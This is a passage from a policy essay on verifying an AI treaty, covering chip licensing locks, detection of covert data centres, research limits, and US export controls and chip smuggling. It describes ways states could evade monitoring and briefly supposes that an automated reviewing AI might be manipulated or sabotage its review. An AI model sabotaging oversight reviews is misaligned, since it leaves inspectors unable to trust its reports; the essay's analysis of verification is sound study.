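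Governments that wanted a treaty next year would have to rely mostly on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who live at a site and can look at the code need fewer sensors than those who may only read a meter. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes a last resort of cutting the power whenever inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors could therefore control declared sites even with poor technology, provided the host government lets them cut the power. A shutdown would disrupt every hospital and business that relied on the data centre, so better monitoring is valuable mainly because it lets legitimate work continue.

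### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers could also build chips that block forbidden work. In one design, a chip needs a digitally signed licence that expires after a set time or amount of computation. Without a new one, the chip slows to about 1% of its normal speed. Another design that Ansari describes would spread up to 10,000 small locks across a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. The chip could also destroy its own circuits if someone tried to open it.

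These chips would lower W instead of raising p. A government that hid some of them would soon be unable to use them, even if nobody found them. A state with advanced laboratories could alter individual chips, but Ansari argues that it could not alter thousands at a reasonable cost, and that a treaty only needs such tampering to leave evidence.

The political objections are harder to answer. Whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's AI, and today the United States would have the most influence over the licences because its companies design most of the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power over its members' reactors. A rival or hackers could also use the licences to cut off a country's data centres in a crisis, as they could with the shutdown switches that MIRI's researchers suggest.

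China would therefore have good reason to avoid American chips with such locks and build its own, and the United States would not trust locks designed by China. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a greater danger than tampering with individual chips, because it would affect a whole production run. Each side would need to examine the other's designs and cut open random samples of chips. Owners would also have to replace their existing chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

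Several governments could share control of licensing, with each licence requiring approval from most of them. Baker and colleagues mention a less threatening arrangement, in which each country licenses its own chips while the other side watches. The rival would see every licence but could not refuse one. It would still learn about undeclared chips, because those would need licences too. This arrangement gives up automatic enforcement, but a racing state is much more likely to accept it.

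### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The owner of a data centre has to protect its models from theft while showing inspectors what it has done with them. In nuclear inspections, a host can cover secret equipment with a cloth, but AI inspectors need to examine the secret model itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides guard a small, separate computing centre where inspectors could test the owner's models and repeat its work. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers so that the owner couldn't rig the results. The owner would control everything that left the building, block radio signals and search departing staff for storage devices. Ideally, the only information to leave would be a pass or fail verdict.

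Secure areas inside chips could serve the same purpose. They let two parties combine their data in a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic. The method is convenient, but it has the security problems of today's chips. A guarded building relies instead on locks and people that each side can choose.

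The monitoring equipment raises a similar problem, because a power sensor could contain a hidden transmitter or a device for sabotage. Both countries could use the same simple, published design, keep the sensors off the internet and let the owner take apart a random sample. In the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, a splitter in the optical cable gives the owner a copy of everything that inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that it consists only of hashes.

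Military work is the hardest to accommodate. An armed force might refuse to let even a guarded computing centre process its war plans, but exempting military data centres would give a racing state an obvious place to train a forbidden model. Measurements taken from outside a site would reveal less about the work, but inspectors could not rule out a large amount of hidden computation without re-running it. Limiting the size of military sites would be more practical. A site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. If military sites were capped at 1,000 H100s, inspectors could leave the work private and check only that each site stayed under the cap and had no fast links to other sites.

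## Finding hidden AI projects

A government that meant to break an AI treaty would probably do it in an undeclared data centre, where it could train on chips missing from the register, without meters or inspectors. Researchers call this a covert project. So p in the treaty inequality depends largely on the chance of finding a hidden site, however closely inspectors watch the declared ones.

### Counting the missing chips

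*How to Catch a GPU* begins with the world's stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, who wrote the paper, think inspectors could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

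That gives a rough upper limit of a million H100-equivalents for the largest hidden cluster. Colossus 2 is projected to be about that size, so the limit excludes only a secret site bigger than the biggest known ones. A hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, because most of the missing chips must belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked at closely.

But the limit holds only if the traced chips are where their owners say they are. Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15% of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites. A government could order a company with well-documented purchases to hand over some of its chips, and the company's records would still look correct until an inspector asked to see the chips. Taking 1% of the chips held by the five largest American owners would yield more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

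Outsiders know even less about China's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Part of this is foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which would be no use for a secret project. Another part is smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025.

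If a treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to find chips made before it took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a secret chip factory is currently a realistic way to avoid this tracking, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

### What a building reveals

A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts at full load, roughly a sixth of what San Diego uses on average. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in satellite images.

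The table shows that smaller sites have fainter outward signs. The times are based on every chip running at full speed, so a real project would take longer.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Outward signs | Access needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Satellites, which need no permission |
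| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Satellites, if the owner hasn't disguised the site |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Mainly records and human sources |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Mainly records and human sources |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10,000-chip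 threshold from this one analysis, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimetres across. But they can photograph only the outside, and they need permission to enter the country's airspace, which a cheating government would refuse.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre in an ordinary-looking building. Most businesses use far less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Inspectors would also have to rule out factories that run around the clock and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States. A hidden site with about 100 H100 chips would draw only about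 0.1 megawatts, making it hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. A government breaking the treaty can also pressure its utilities to falsify their records.

All this assumes that nobody has tried hard to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state does try, outsiders can't rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A facility with the power of 100,000 could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks.

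### Invoices, spies and employees

Most evidence of smaller sites is in written records and people's memories. Chipmakers and their distributors know who bought their products, and building permits and company filings may show where the equipment went. These records are most useful for identifying a buyer whose purchases are too large for its known business. They are less useful for finding a small site, which needs fewer orders and permits.

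Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that agencies watch for chip rentals and the hiring of people with the right skills. American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, from the first in 1972 to New START, let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors and forbade interference with them. An AI treaty could include the same rule.

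A sudden stop in publishing can also be a sign of a hidden project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin in a letter that they were probably working on a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers left their companies and published nothing for a year, a rival would want to know where they had gone. Some would have innocent explanations, so inspectors would need the right to interview them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

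Whistleblowers can report things that sensors can't detect, including a project's purpose. Scher would model an AI whistleblower programme on one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would add anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families. Protecting families would matter a great deal in an authoritarian country, where relatives are likely to suffer for a defection. Even these measures would not guarantee an early warning, since the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme hidden for a long time.

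AI may make human sources less useful by reducing the number of people a secret project needs. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the figure were right and held for a whole project, 25 people could do the work of 300, and a government could choose those 25 for their loyalty.

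### Why a fixed limit wears out

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. The site would shrink from one that is hard to hide to one that looks like a hospital from above, but the project would be just as dangerous. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the building and its electricity bill would shrink even faster.

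A limit on computation would have to fall at the same rate. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four treaty proposals that name a figure set their bans between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. A high limit is much easier to enforce by looking for buildings, since only a large site can break it in a reasonable time, but it becomes too loose sooner as algorithms improve. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ leaves more room for better algorithms, but a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it.

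Developers are also getting better at training AI over slow connections, which would let a state spread one project across many small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* concludes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work, because anyone might be hiding enough computers to do it.

The factor of three applies when thousands of researchers look for improvements and often publish them. A hidden team would have to find its own improvements or steal them. Governments could therefore slow the decline by restricting research, if they could tell whether other governments were doing the same.

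### Can anyone verify a limit on research?

Research is much harder to detect than training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in one server, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Ideas that work on eight chips often fail on 8,000, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A team that wants to advance the frontier therefore eventually has to run larger experiments, which are easier for inspectors to detect. The number of people with the necessary skills is also small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly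 because companies and investors obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use. Eight are for covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. They range from whistleblower channels to sting operations against people willing to work on a secret project. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is having leaders announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

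One of the most useful measures would check declared chips for signs of hidden research. Suppose a secret team discovers a better training method on a small cluster and wants to use it on a large one. If the treaty's monitoring system covers every large cluster, inspectors can review the code for each training run and ask about any method they haven't seen before. The team could then use its discovery only on its own few chips. This wouldn't stop a state with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem of all.

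#### The price in privacy and scientific freedom

Several of the 28 mechanisms would be hard to accept in a free society. Researchers in sensitive fields might have to register their plans, submit results for approval before publication, and use computers that record their work. Another mechanism would use software to scan everything users ask an AI system for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, but a treaty would require them to prove to foreign inspectors that they scan everything.

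Scher warns that governments could abuse these powers for political repression, suppress legitimate research, or leak the secrets they collect. He prefers automated reviews that alert a human only when they find something suspicious. That would protect privacy better than having an inspector read every file, provided the people being checked could not manipulate the reviewing AI and the AI did not sabotage the review. Polygraph tests would be somewhat demeaning to researchers and bring little benefit, since scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening.

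As AI systems take over research, monitoring researchers becomes easier in one way and harder in another. Close surveillance of an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a scientist. But a government can easily copy an AI, and the copies don't expose a hidden project by changing jobs, attending conferences or defecting, as scientists can.

In a discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, people who fear superintelligence disagreed widely about scientific freedom. The plan would make research ideas public. A commenter objected that somebody would then probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances. The project's side answered that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the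 risks. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials supervised the secret research together and it produced such an algorithm. Both governments would know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy would therefore not reassure the two rivals about each other, though it would keep the method from terrorists and smaller states.

### The hidden share in Plan A

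The most detailed public analysis of covert projects accompanies Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that American enforcement is competent.

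Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips can be a lot of chips, because the stock is growing fast. The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the present total. Between 0.1% and 1.4% of that stock would be 200,000 to 2.8 million, and the upper figure is more than twice the projected size of Colossus 2.

The plan tolerates this because everyone else would have far more computing power. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Plan A also lets computing power grow while holding back better algorithms, because a secret team could steal an algorithm much more easily than a million chips. If a treaty instead dismantled most of the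 world's chips, each hidden chip would be more valuable. A hundred thousand hidden chips would be 0.05% of the total in Plan A, but could be the largest cluster on Earth if everyone else gave theirs up.

The estimate of a decade depends heavily on chips being the main constraint on progress. Recent evidence from Anthropic makes this less certain. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic's researchers had vast numbers of chips for their experiments,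 which a hidden team would lack. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely. Still, a secret project that started with AI systems already good at research might need much less than a decade. An agreement made before such systems exist would be considerably safer than one made afterwards.

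#### Does a pause let others catch up?

Critics of Plan A object that a pause would use up America's lead. If neither country may go beyond a certain level, the one behind can catch up. If the agreement then collapsed, several countries and dozens of laboratories might be close to superintelligence instead of one or two. They would also have far more chips than today and could quickly switch them to a race.

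According to the plan, a covert project would be too slow to overtake anyone, and by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring would leave little doubt that none existed. That would address the fear of secret cheating, but only if the lie detectors work. The US could still lose its lead, because China could catch up while obeying every rule. This chance to catch up is meant to attract China, which would otherwise expect to lose the race. A US government that wanted above all to stay ahead would have good reason to refuse the plan, even if inspectors could find every chip.

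How long the agreement would last is just as important. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the people who wrote the plan give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. By those figures, the agreement would have an almost even chance of failing before a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips could finish. Friedman also argues more broadly that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

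### Would anyone find out in time?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long a covert AI project would stay secret. Syria's secret nuclear reactor offers a rough comparison. American intelligence officials believe that Syria began building it in 2001, and they identified it as a reactor only in 2007. The discovery still came in time, because the reactor was not yet running when Israel bombed it that September.

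Six years would be far too long at the present speed of AI progress. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold each year and double 20 times in six years.

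The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests leave out the messiness of real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

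Both measures come from companies that train on enormous clusters and learn from millions of customers, so neither applies directly to a hidden project. A team with 1% of the world's chips, cut off from published research by a treaty, would advance more slowly, and whether it could be detected in time depends on how much more slowly.

The table shows why by giving the chance that others discover a covert project before it finishes, assuming they are equally likely to discover it in any month.

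| Average time to discovery | Project needs 1 year | Project needs 3 years | Project needs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 15% | 39% | 81% |
| 2 years | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 6 months | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a hidden project needs a decade to finish, intelligence services that take six years on average to discover such projects would find it before then four times out of five, well above the 50% needed to deter cheating in the treaty section's starting example. If it needs only a year, the average time to discovery would have to be 17 months or less to reach 50%. Taking chips away from a potential cheater therefore makes a successful breakout less likely and gives everyone else longer to notice.

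The other parties also need time to respond. If they took six months to restart their own programmes, they would have to discover a one-year project in its first six months. With an average time to discovery of two years, the chance of that is 22%, compared with 39% for discovering it at any point during the year.

Much of the delay in exposing a hidden AI project may come between the first suspicion and evidence that other governments accept, as it did with Soviet biological weapons. If the suspicion is about a building full of chips, a short-notice inspection could settle it within days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever used that right.

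## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send certain goods abroad. A country that makes something its rival needs can use them to withhold it without any other country's consent, whereas inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in. The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence for these chips.

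In the treaty inequality, these controls mainly lower W, the value of successful cheating. No treaty exists yet, so the controls only affect how fast China can race.

### What needs a licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make chips. It also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology, even after another company builds them into a server abroad. Because a few firms in the United States and allied countries dominate the supply chain, these rules cover nearly all the best AI chips.

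The controls have cut China off from ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chinese factories can still print fine patterns on older machines by making several passes, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, notes that TSMC and Samsung both used this method before they had better machines.

In October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip plants. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had to withdraw only employees with US passports, so Chinese factories kept expert help with many of their foreign machines.

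### From the first ban to the H200

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that manufacturers could easily get around the second condition, for example by selling chips whose connection speed the buyer could change later. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023.

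A month before that change, Huawei had released a phone with a Chinese-made processor of the 7-nanometre generation. The controls were supposed to keep China at 14 to 16 nanometres, which means coarser circuits.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips and had imported from South Korea. Journalists had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile the memory.

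The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen countries could buy chips freely, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and everyone else faced caps and conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS had previously refused licences for these sales by default, and would now judge each application separately. Nvidia could sell China no more than half the volume it sold in the United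 States, and had to check its customers and submit the chips to laboratory tests.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If each was about as powerful as an H100, they would have added nearly a third to China's estimated stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But none had shipped by 11 May, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

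### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company could rent the best American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, even though it could not buy them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries in October 2023 if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted.

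The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. It also applies when the access goes to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries. The rule still applies if the company rents the computing power through an intermediary.

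The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, and roughly 750 H100s would reach the threshold.

The threshold is low. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about 15 days to do the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a training run, but more than four years to do 10²⁶. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of ten sites would therefore stay below it, unless BIS decided that using all the chips for one training run made the sites linked.

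#### Knowing the customer's customer

Exporters must now find out who directly or indirectly owns and controls the customers of the data centres they supply. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew the sale needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). This presumption gives exporters good reason to investigate those customers.

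A data centre that starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs a licence even if its chips are already installed, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face future restrictions on what they can import.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. About 40 other countries already faced such a requirement. Exporters don't need a licence to supply buyers in the five countries that are headquartered in the United States, provided they report the shipments every month.

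Chinese chip designers could also have advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's if the companies that made or packaged the chips certified that the chips were not powerful enough to need a licence. The November rule largely closes this route. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

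#### The gaps

Data centres inside the United States are the most obvious gap. Supplying them involves no export, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, warned in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the rule could move China's rented computing power to the United States.

The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from one short-video company. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a chip is ranking videos or doing something else, just as they cannot easily tell inference from training, so a lenient reading of the exemption could undo much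 of the rule.

A company could also challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell cloud companies that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because nothing was shipped to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, which the House passed in January 2026, to give it authority over remote access. BIS now says the October 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies on such rules, but the change of position is real, and a judge would probably ask BIS to explain it.

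Enforcement may matter more than any of this. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but Commerce has to enforce it. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not said what criteria it will use.

### Smuggled chips

A smuggler usually sets up a shell company in a country that can import the chips legally. The company imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, and others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

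US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The most politically damaging case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of helping divert chips to China.

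On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said he had never believed this. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

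The Times also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

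Nobody knows the full scale of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough electricity to run over a million H100s, and newer chips would do more computation with the same power.

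Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence that AI servers are reaching China comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the average price of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry and keeps much of its evidence for paying customers, so outsiders can't fully check its total.

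### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies in November 2026. For clusters suitable for training frontier models, it estimates the share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Other estimates differ. In April, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The totals are just as uncertain. If 1.2 million is a third of China's frontier-usable compute, the total would be 3.6 million, which is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million for all of China's chips.

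ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This makes the November rule easier to enforce, because officials can begin with the two companies that run those sites. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

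In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop more than half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the essay's title. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can steal American models or train their own on the outputs of American models (distillation).

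The rule is already having an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and bankers are reconsidering a loan for chips that ByteDance would have rented. Chinese companies are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

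Rented chips are much less of a problem for a future treaty than smuggled ones. A rented chip in Johor is in a known building outside China, where inspectors could visit it and the Malaysian government could cut its power. A smuggled chip has false papers and an unknown address, which suits a covert project. If the November rule leads Chinese companies to smuggle more chips because they can't rent them, it will lower W but also make cheating harder to detect.

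### Where is the chip?

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a message from a trusted server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

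The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance its response time allows, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to respond. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A response within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen without revealing the chip's exact location or what it was calculating.

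Such checks would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The higher total is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case.

A smuggler could avoid a location check by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Officials would notice that the chip had stopped responding, but probably only after it had reached China. A skilled thief might also extract the chip's secret key and use it to make another device respond from the expected location. And a chip in Johor passes the check even if a laboratory in Beijing is using it remotely. Location checks therefore must be combined with checks on customers.

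Industry groups told Congress in 2025 that tracking requirements would be burdensome and needed a technical review first. Nvidia said that chips with hidden controls would lose foreign customers' trust, and Chinese officials questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure. The industry had an obvious interest in selling chips without restrictions, and checking a chip's location by signal delay requires neither a back door nor a way to switch the chip off. On 30 November, during the scandal, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software.

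### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon write several of these controls into law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
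| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Direct the US government to negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools for China, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers itself |

Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent, so either negotiators shortened the ban that week or the reports conflict. Negotiators have also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would require these companies to get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

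None of the three measures was law by 4 December. Congress still had to pass the defence package, which it has done every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. The White House and Nvidia had both lobbied in 2025 to remove a similar measure, but Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China.

### Does a longer lead bring caution?

The main argument for controls is that they slow the follower and give the leader time to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they will release models faster with less testing, and governments will be reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its controls and stopping distillation. It expects safety talks with China to go best from that position. As an American developer, Anthropic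 would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

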